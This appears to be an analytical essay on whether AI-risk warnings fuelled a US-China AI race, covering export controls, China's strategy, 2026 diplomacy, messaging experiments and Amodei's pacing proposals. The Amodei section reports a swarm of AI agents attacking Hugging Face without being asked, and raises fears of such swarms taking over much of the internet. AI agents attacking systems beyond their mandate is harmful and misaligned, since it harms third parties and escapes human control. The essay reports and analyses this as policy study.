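There is a strong case that governments would have raced even without the warnings. Americans were talking about a race by 2017, and in 2026 the president kept it going over the objections of company leaders who had helped promote it. Europe is a useful comparison because nobody expects a European government to rule the world with AI. Yet the European Commission has announced a €20 billion initiative to build giant computing centres, and France's president announced about €110 billion in investment pledges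 at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to AI Now. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of how companies influence AI policy, notes that the Commission's president openly called for deregulation in October 2025. Governments evidently compete over AI for jobs and investment even when they aren't seeking a decisive advantage. Europeans might have been copying the American race, but they could also see for themselves that the technology was valuable.

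The defence has a logical problem, however. If two fires reach a house at the same moment and either could have burned it down, removing one would not have saved the house. An investigator who asks only what would have happened without each fire would conclude that both were harmless. Rivalry, lobbying and warnings may have overlapped in this way. A weak result on the dependence test is good evidence that an idea had little influence only when nothing else was strong enough to take its place.

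The causes may also have worked only in combination. In the illustrative game between two states, a government with a prize of 5 raced only if it thought its rival was at least 69 per cent likely to race. With a prize of 10, that threshold fell to 12.5 per cent. Suppose that ordinary rivalry raises officials' estimate of the chance that China will race from 10 to 40 per cent, and that warnings raise their estimate of the prize from 5 to 10. Neither change alone would make them race, but both together would, so explaining their decision by rivalry alone or by the warnings alone would be only partly right.

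The date the race began is harder to settle. Chip controls of some kind were likely, but without the former CSET staff who worked on them, they might have come a year or more later, perhaps after ChatGPT had made the case for them obvious. In the meantime, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's H100 chips legally. So the community may have brought forward an important policy even if it didn't create the rivalry behind it. This is a guess, and the crisis over Taiwan would have pushed towards early controls even without those staff.

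How hard a country races depends largely on money, and most of the money has been private. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, about seven times what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. Competition between American companies has therefore driven the pace more than anything officials read. Some members of the AI risk community helped to create that competition. Researchers who were alarmed by OpenAI's rapid progress left to found Anthropic, which became one of its main rivals. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding another team usually makes the race more dangerous. If warnings sped up the race, they may have done so more by influencing the laboratories than by influencing Washington.

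The defence is weakest on what governments were racing towards. Rivalry with China gives a reason to want better weapons, and lobbying gives a reason to want fewer rules and more contracts, but neither gives much reason to treat AGI as a finish line. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's strategy as resting on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will win a permanent advantage. This goes too far as a description of the whole government, since none of the main policy documents makes that claim, and Sacks and Krishnan rejected the idea that AGI was near. It is much more plausible as a description of the officials who tightened the chip controls after ChatGPT and the commission that asked for a Manhattan Project.

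Even this idea arguably came from a company first. In 2017, seven years before the commission proposed an AGI Manhattan Project, Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly telling intelligence officials about one. But OpenAI was close to the community that worried about AGI, and few other companies were talking to the government about AGI at the time. Without that community, America would probably still have restricted chips, bought military AI and quarrelled with China over who led the industry, but it would have had less reason to think that one side could win the contest for good.

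## Whether China responded by racing

Merton's bank failed because depositors feared it would and withdrew their money. The American belief in a race can fulfil itself only if it changes what China does. The more careful accusers predicted that it would. That prediction has had some time to come true, since Americans have been talking about an AI race for nine years and by 2025 their president was using it to justify orders.

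### Plans and money

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, which is a plan to get people to use AI. It aims for the adoption rate of AI-equipped devices and software agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Liu reports in Transformer that she found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for bringing the internet into ordinary industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with China's demographic problems.

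The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to a method. The commitment may be even weaker in Chinese, because the usual term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI" and suggests a tool with many uses. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as American security analysts did in 2018.

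Matt Sheehan, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Liu that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology could do for its goals five years from now. That approach suggests the Party doesn't expect AI to end the competition for good.

Liu also points out that a state-led attempt to build AGI would need huge numbers of chips under one authority, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring them together. Chinese developers also have less private money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the better known, raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, and the much larger Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, but this is still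 far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody yet sees the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also say that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence.

Much of this evidence would also suggest that the United States isn't racing. None of the five American policy documents from 2023 to 2026 makes AGI a goal either, and the US government hasn't gathered the country's chips into one project. The American attempt to build AGI is mostly private. China's official plans are therefore good evidence that its government isn't running an AGI Manhattan Project, but its companies' efforts also matter to whether China is racing in the way America is.

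### Reasons for suspicion

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards the real goal, superintelligence. NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite the article as a counterpoint to their own view.

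Wu sells cloud computing, so his speech deserves the same suspicion as an American chief executive's testimony about China. His colleagues and rivals also don't agree on what AGI is. The usual view in Silicon Valley is that AGI will come from training larger language models on more chips. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), think true AGI will need a body and have to interact with the physical world. A laboratory that holds this view might pursue AGI seriously without building an enormous data centre.

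The Chinese state does help fund AI. In January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and Zhipu has taken money from funds controlled by Chinese cities. These sums are substantial, but the whole national fund is smaller than Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

The Chinese government has also become more protective of its researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might give away secrets, or that Americans might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. These precautions don't show that the government expects superintelligence, because it would take them with any technology it thought strategic.

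Chinese laboratories also share much of their work. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly promoted open-source AI abroad. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". A country that is behind gives up little by calling for others to share, but it gives up much more by publishing its own best models. A government that saw those models as the beginnings of a weapon that could decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its laboratories publish them.

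The hardest problem is distinguishing what China wants to do from what it has the resources to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that because Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on computing power. If so, some of China's apparent restraint is a result of the American controls and might disappear if they were lifted.

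Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China came fairly close to testing whether China was racing. A government that thought the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest would presumably want every good chip it could get. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to develop their own chips, in which he thought they were probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Accepting worse hardware to depend less on America makes much more sense for a country that expects a long competition than for one that expects the race to be decided in two or three years.

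This was an imperfect test. Bessent had an interest in suggesting that the sales had done little for China, and the H200 was only Nvidia's second-tier chip. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad until the Commerce Department restricted this the same week. Still, if the Chinese government had been in a desperate hurry, it would probably have found a way to buy more H200s.

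China may also be content to come second and copy the results, as Karl Mueller of RAND suggested. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If Kratsios was right, the thefts fit Mueller's suggestion, but a country trying to win would also steal.

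### Chips and rare earths

China's response to the export controls is much easier to see than any response to talk of superintelligence. In the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole Chinese chip industry to support advanced AI hardware. In May 2024 the government launched its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined.

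As part of this effort, China is trying to build its own machine for printing the most advanced chips, which requires extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells such machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a working prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Some of Reuters' sources called the project China's Manhattan Project. The prototype could produce the light but hadn't yet made usable chips. The government was aiming to reach that stage by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

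China did have a project that people compared to the Manhattan Project, but it was for making chips. It was part of an effort that had been going for about six years and had begun well before the export controls of October 2022. By then the Dutch government, under American pressure, had already kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. The 2022 controls probably added urgency to work already under way and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers they had previously avoided.

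China also retaliated directly. By May 2025 it had banned or restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Western factories need for electric cars and other products. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which the United States takes harsher measures and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Triolo similarly fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, which makes most of their chips, in ways it wouldn't otherwise have considered. This is close to the attack that Katzke and Futerman warned of, so the decisive-advantage claim could do great harm without producing a race.

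None of China's documented responses to the chip controls required anyone there to believe in a decisive AI advantage. A government that loses access to important parts will try to make its own, whatever it wants them for, and this makes the accusation harder to support. China responded most clearly to the chip controls, and the decisive-advantage claim explains the later controls better than the original ones. The accusers' most plausible argument is therefore that the claim led to the controls of 2023 to 2025, which then sped up China's push to make its own chips.

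That would be an ordinary but serious security dilemma, in which the race is to make chips rather than superintelligence. It could later become a race to superintelligence, since having plenty of advanced chips would allow China to enter one even if it had built the factories for other reasons.

### Reactions to the rhetoric

In 2025, Triolo wrote that officials in Beijing certainly knew about the American story of a race to decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. He knows the Chinese technology industry well, but he gives no source for this, and the officials may have thought it through since.

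The US-China commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, in November 2024, should have been the strongest provocation. A Chinese official who took it literally would have concluded that the United States intended to build a machine smarter than any human and was already seeking the money. Yet the Five-Year Plan published sixteen months later contained only the cautious phrase about exploring paths. Perhaps Chinese officials noticed that the commission couldn't make policy and that Congress hadn't funded the idea. They could also have responded in secret, but a programme large enough to matter would need so many scarce chips that Chinese companies would soon notice the shortage.

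The Action Plan of July 2025 was harder to ignore because it came from the White House. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. She told Liu that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings pointed to its first line, which declares a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

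This is a single remark by an unnamed person, repeated by an American who was already critical of the race framing. Chinese advocates of guardrails may also have had a reason to blame American policy for their difficulties when speaking to a sympathetic visitor. But the remark is plausible, partly because David Sacks had cited China in the same way to defend the repeal of Biden's safety order. An official in Beijing who wanted looser rules could now quote the White House to make the same argument about the United States.

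The remark also describes a different harm from the usual accusation that China started a crash programme. If cautious people lose arguments, Chinese companies could build roughly what they would have built anyway, but with fewer precautions. There is little sign so far that the cautious side has lost the larger argument. At a summit in Paris five months before, China had presented a new network of AI safety organisations at a closed meeting that Triolo attended. Three days after the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that he wanted a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But a government can say such things while its regulators quietly relax, and Li's proposal also helped China by making Washington look selfish.

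### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI became a bigger subject each time. If the warnings had locked the two countries into a race, it ought to have been a bad year for talks.

The American position changed abruptly. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, and conservatives attacked him for it. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within months, Bessent was leading the American side of the talks.

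The May summit produced general promises of stability and better communication about AI risks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi was mainly trying to extend the trade-war truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. In September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries competed in AI but had more reasons to cooperate, according to a Xinhua report in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He said they should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people had to keep control of the technology.

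The two governments then announced the same agreement in different words. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report that quotes both texts, the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

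The American name for AI could easily mislead. Three days earlier, Trump had decided that his government would call all AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" sounded wrong, so the word entered diplomacy without Bostrom's meaning. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. That was probably just politeness, but it also let Chinese diplomats avoid committing, even nominally, to a contest over superintelligence.

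The planned agenda is more revealing. Bessent mentioned AI agents that people can't control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two countries expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Rendall and colleagues had recommended something similar. They argue that joint safety research could succeed even if every treaty failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

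Six days after that speech, the Commerce Department published new rules against Chinese companies renting advanced chips remotely. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rules. Bessent, who was in charge of talking to China about AI, had thus helped to cut off some of China's computing power in the week of the summit. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump.

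After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never be able to launch a major military operation without human involvement. If that is accurate, it goes further than the understanding between Biden and Xi in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua's account, summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked more generally for AI to stay under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither country has explained how the agreement would work. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

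### Did the stakes bring them to the table?

Defenders of the AI risk community could argue that it deserves some credit for the talks about uncontrollable agents. Such talks make sense only if both sides think AI might be that dangerous, and the community had been saying so for longer than almost anyone. As in the two-state game, a government has a use for a treaty only if it takes the danger seriously.

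The timing supports a more ordinary explanation, at least in part: officials seem to have responded to a danger they could examine, as with Trump's order on model testing. The talks came after a year in which AI had become alarmingly good at hacking, and much of the agenda concerns things that agents and cyber tools can already do or may soon be able to do.

Trade also mattered. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who prepared the AI talks, were also their countries' chief trade negotiators. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about their economic consultations in New York and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. China wanted fewer export controls, and Trump wanted to sell soybeans. AI risk may have been a subject on which both sides could show progress without conceding much.

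The agreements would also be compatible with a race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept adding missiles for another two decades. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

The warnings about danger probably helped a little, by giving both governments a respectable subject to discuss and some of the vocabulary. It is harder to see how the claim of decisive advantage helped. Officials who fully accepted it would have been reluctant to teach a rival how to test its models, because better testing would also help the rival build them faster.

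### Proof without a race

Evidence to November 2026 supports the third link for chips but not, so far, for superintelligence. China responded to American controls with a large and expensive programme to replace American technology, but it has not visibly responded to American talk of AGI with its own AGI programme. The finding on superintelligence is not very certain, because limited chips would produce much the same behaviour as limited ambition, and because Chinese companies have spoken more boldly since late 2025. Rendall and colleagues may still be right that China will feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

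American officials have found confirmation of a race without waiting for China to start one. DeepSeek's R1 was a commercial model from a private company, but within days of its release Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Shuxian Liu and David Widder (2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about R1. They describe a loop in which DeepSeek succeeded using a chip that the export controls allowed, and a House committee then treated that success as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed to be tighter.

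Chinese state media drew the opposite lesson from the same chip. One article on Xinhua's website accused the United States of trying to strangle China's industrial development, and said that DeepSeek had destroyed the illusion that controls could hold Chinese AI back. Each government could therefore see R1 as a reason to continue what it was already doing. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were also pleased with DeepSeek, but noted that it still relied on Nvidia's software.

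Liu and Widder's method is good at showing how people used R1 in arguments. It can't show that the arguments changed policy, and the House committee would probably have wanted tighter controls anyway. But the loop Liu and Widder describe doesn't need the third link, because any impressive Chinese product would be enough, including one that would have appeared if nobody had heard of decisive advantage. Triolo makes a similar mistake when he writes that the arms race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". His examples, DeepSeek and Huawei's chip industry, show that China can compete, but not that it has adopted the American goal.

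Better information about China might not break the loop either. In the two-state game, a government that valued the prize highly enough raced even if it thought its rival probably wouldn't. An official who valued the prize that highly could read the AI+ Initiative, find only plans for factories and hospitals, and still want to race because of a one-in-five chance that China had a hidden programme. Only someone who thinks the prize is smaller, or the danger greater, has much reason to find China's published plans reassuring.

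R1 does not confirm that China was racing. Stronger evidence would be the government taking chips from companies that use them for ordinary products and giving them to one project. China's best laboratories would also stop publishing their models, many of their researchers would stop publishing at all, and China would buy every H200 it could get. By late 2026 China had done almost none of this, though it had kept some of its researchers from leaving the country.

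## How the form of a warning changes the response

The AI risk community had some control over what American officials heard, but none over China's actions or how those officials interpreted them. A few researchers have tested how much the wording of a warning changes people's reactions, mostly on people with no say in policy.

### Tests on voters, forum readers and players

The most relevant experiment, and one of the oldest, is in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. One of its two funders was Good Ventures, so the donors who launched CSET in the same month, January 2019, also paid for research into how Americans react to talk of a race.

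In the experiment, described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. Some then read a short news article. One version was nationalist, another warned about the risks of an arms race, and a third appealed to common humanity.

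Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicating the dangers of a US–China race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". A person can want to avoid an arms race with China and also want better AI weapons than China has, without noticing that pursuing the second goal makes the first harder to achieve. An official warned only that races are dangerous may agree and still approve the next weapons budget.

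In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, even people who read no article had just learned from the survey that the race was starting. The experiment therefore compared different ways of talking about a race, and it can't show how such talk affects someone who wasn't already thinking about one.

Newer surveys measure opinion without comparing messages, but they suggest that American voters care less about winning than their politicians do. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules for AI even when told that America might lose its lead as a result. TIME reported similar scepticism among both Republicans and Democrats. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43 per cent of respondents called it extremely or very important for the United States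 to lead the world in AI, although three times as many thought China was ahead as thought America was. People who believe their country is losing don't necessarily demand that it win. Officials may respond differently, because they could be blamed if China gets ahead, while ordinary voters won't be.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of opinion in several countries, finds that people who see AI as riskier are keener to put safety before innovation. The AI risk community would hope for that result, though some of these respondents may simply be cautious about everything. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most.

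A much smaller online test used a scenario close to the decisive-advantage claim. The 42 participants came from a chat group for readers of a forum that the AI risk community uses. About half first read a scenario in which they were president of the United States. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI had begun improving itself rapidly, and that within days or weeks China would give the AI control of the country's systems, including the armed forces. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. After deciding whether to order it, these participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The other half made the same estimates without reading the scenario.

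| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves into a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

If the scenario had no effect, differences this large would occur about one time in 25. People who had just faced the crisis thought cooperation was more likely, but 38 per cent of them, about eight people, had also ordered the strike. Their estimates also don't show that they had become keener on cooperation, since someone may expect a treaty only because they expect a disaster first.

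The richest evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and technology companies that are all trying to build what its designers call radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

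The players usually raced. Companies sided with their own governments and assured them that safety came first, but often neglected it in private. Stealing a rival's models or algorithms was one of the most common moves. Governments reacted late, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players could agree to slow down, but usually only when a government imposed the agreement, and even then they often deceived one another. Nearly all the games that ended well still involved coordination.

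The games only partly supported the idea of a single winner, because several teams often reached the goal at the same time. The facilitators became much more worried that fear of AI could lead to a direct war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and came to think that guarantees of this kind, for democracies and non-democracies alike, were critical. In the two-state game, such a guarantee would make coming second less harmful, which none of the usual warnings is meant to do.

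Some of these results follow from the design, because the game's creators set out to model a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The evidence also comes from three people's memories of how others played, and the three didn't compare games that began with different warnings.

Unlike survey respondents or players, officials hear a warning many times, through aides, lobbyists and political opponents, alongside classified intelligence that may contradict it, and they have to answer for what they decide. A message that shifts a voter's opinion by a few points might have no effect on a cabinet secretary, or a large one. The most direct evidence about a serving official is still JD Vance's answer after reading "AI 2027", in which he worried that China wouldn't pause.

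### Telling governments very little

Some members of the AI risk community had argued for keeping quiet about how powerful AI might become. Their argument applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard. Officials who think of AI as another useful technology, like electricity, have little reason to gamble on being first. But silence encourages caution only until someone tells officials about AGI, and that person may have something to sell, as Sam Altman reportedly did in 2017. If everyone worried about loss of control had said nothing, officials might have heard about AGI mainly from companies asking for money.

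Keeping quiet also requires the cooperation of everyone who knows, because one widely read essay is enough to end the silence, even if hundreds of others say nothing. Aschenbrenner needed nobody's permission to publish *Situational Awareness*.

One argument for briefing governments early is that they will probably learn about the potential for decisive AI advantage anyway. A government can't write sensible rules for a technology it doesn't understand, and writing any rules takes a long time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which he says went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising similarly found that governments in their games were always dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they controlled the pace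 of development or invested in looking ahead.

Events since 2023 partly support this case. Biden's officials kept much of the warning about danger, and Trump's officials asked to inspect new models after learning about Mythos, partly from Anthropic. In both cases, officials who knew more about AI took some precautions, but briefing them evidently didn't stop them from competing with China.

One reason to be careful about when to warn officials is that the earlier they are briefed, the more likely it is that racing is the only thing they can do in response. Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because people could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. An official convinced about AGI in 2017 could have taken even fewer precautions, because there was no dangerous model to test and no developer to license, but could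 have started funding a race immediately.

The response also depends on what the briefing contains. To regulate AI, officials need to know what systems can do, how they fail and how fast they are improving, but they don't need a theory about who would end up ruling the world. An official may well ask about that, though, and a briefer who obviously avoids the question will lose credibility.

### Saying that nobody wins

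Max Tegmark's warning of a "suicide race" is the purest example of a warning that winning would be pointless. It can make officials cautious only if they believe that their own scientists, and not just a careless rival's, would lose control of a superintelligence. They must also think that the rival either believes the same thing or can't build one soon.

A recent model suggests that convincing the rival may be the more important part. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Two players differ in capability and are uncertain whether the prize exists, and the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning. There are four possible outcomes:

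- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both would rather pause, but each is afraid that the other will take advantage.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up.

Many Americans fear the fourth case. In the model, it ends when the player who is behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when that player's chips are cut off. If that is right, a persuasive warning in Beijing could do more for American security than another round of export controls. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar when it urged both governments to use their new dialogue to share their worries about loss of control and begin discussing the pace of development. But this result depends on the model's assumptions, and Chinese officials have reason to distrust an American who tells them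 that AI is too dangerous to build.

Officials may also not believe the warning. Nobody can demonstrate losing control of a machine that doesn't exist, and the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe in the Leuven preprint is the median answer to a survey. If years pass without a disaster, people who have heard the prediction many times will take it less seriously.

Worse, officials may believe in the danger and conclude that they had better be the ones to handle it. Michael Kuiken of the US-China commission gave roughly that answer when Axios asked him about losing control of AGI. Some of the people giving the warning encourage this reaction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for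 it. If Amodei is right, the danger is a reason to prefer careful builders, and most governments will think their own companies are more careful than their rivals'.

### Saying that rivals will attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI with a warning for officials who care about national power and don't believe in runaway machines. According to a summary in Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, they argued that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt, if necessary by attacking data centres. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

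*Superintelligence Strategy*, like the argument about war in *The Manhattan Trap*, uses the decisive-advantage claim against racing. To accept its argument, officials need only believe that China could detect and disrupt a bid for superintelligence, and would accept the risk of doing so. They don't have to trust China or worry about alignment. The argument also benefits from Schmidt's and Wang's records on military AI, which make them hard to dismiss as pacifists.

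The experiments slightly support the warning. In Intelligence Rising, losing sides regularly attacked, and more than a third of the people who read the online crisis scenario ordered a strike. But they were playing the American president, and their target was China. A government that learns that sabotage is the natural response to a rival's progress may prepare to sabotage its rivals as well as to defend itself. China would then have good reason to think that America was planning an attack.

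Officials could also accept the argument and respond by hiding the project. They could put the data centres underground, keep the staff on guarded sites and say nothing in public, which is close to what Aschenbrenner wanted for other reasons. A hidden project is harder to sabotage but also harder to inspect, so hiding it would make a treaty less likely.

Deterrence works only if each side knows what would trigger an attack. Because data centres look alike from outside, a nervous government might bomb a harmless one, or wait too long to act against a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* is probably most useful as an argument against a highly publicised government crash programme. It is less useful against several private companies that approach superintelligence gradually while selling chatbots, since there may be no obvious moment when the race begins.

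### Asking for a lead and for restraint

Many people in the AI risk community and the companies close to it have preferred to ask for a lead and safety together. Aschenbrenner argued for a "healthy lead", part of which would provide time for safety. Anthropic later proposed that the United States and its allies stop China from evading export controls and copying American models. It thought this might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and said a lead that large would also help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about safety.

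The plan appeals politically because it doesn't require anyone in Washington to accept defeat. But it produces caution only if officials believe a lead can be large enough and are willing to give up some of it once they have it. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Futerman had already doubted that officials frightened into getting ahead would then relax. Different people may also be in charge by then.

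Supporters say that the lead is easier to keep than officials assume. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, worth one or two years of progress, which leaves room for safety rules. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind, but says that much of its speed comes from learning from American models and published techniques. Without that help, Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about that much longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

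These are estimates about an untested situation, and the article acknowledges counterarguments. But if they are roughly right, the choice between safety and leadership is less harsh than the usual American argument assumes. A warning that included such figures would tell officials what they would give up by being cautious, which Zhang and Dafoe's experiment suggests they need to know.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement on pace that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development if China refuses a mutual deal. That threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also persuade Chinese officials that the United States cares more about staying ahead than about safety.

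### Amodei's essay and Trump's answer

Dario Amodei called for an American lead in AI long before he asked his own industry to slow down. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei, 2025). In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said the common objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, was "absolutely correct".

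Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since roughly the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

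Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

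Amodei proposed slowing AI development, not halting it. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he wanted democracies to slow down by no more than their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese lead, he wrote, would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) notes that he backed limits on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and measures to stop China from copying American models.

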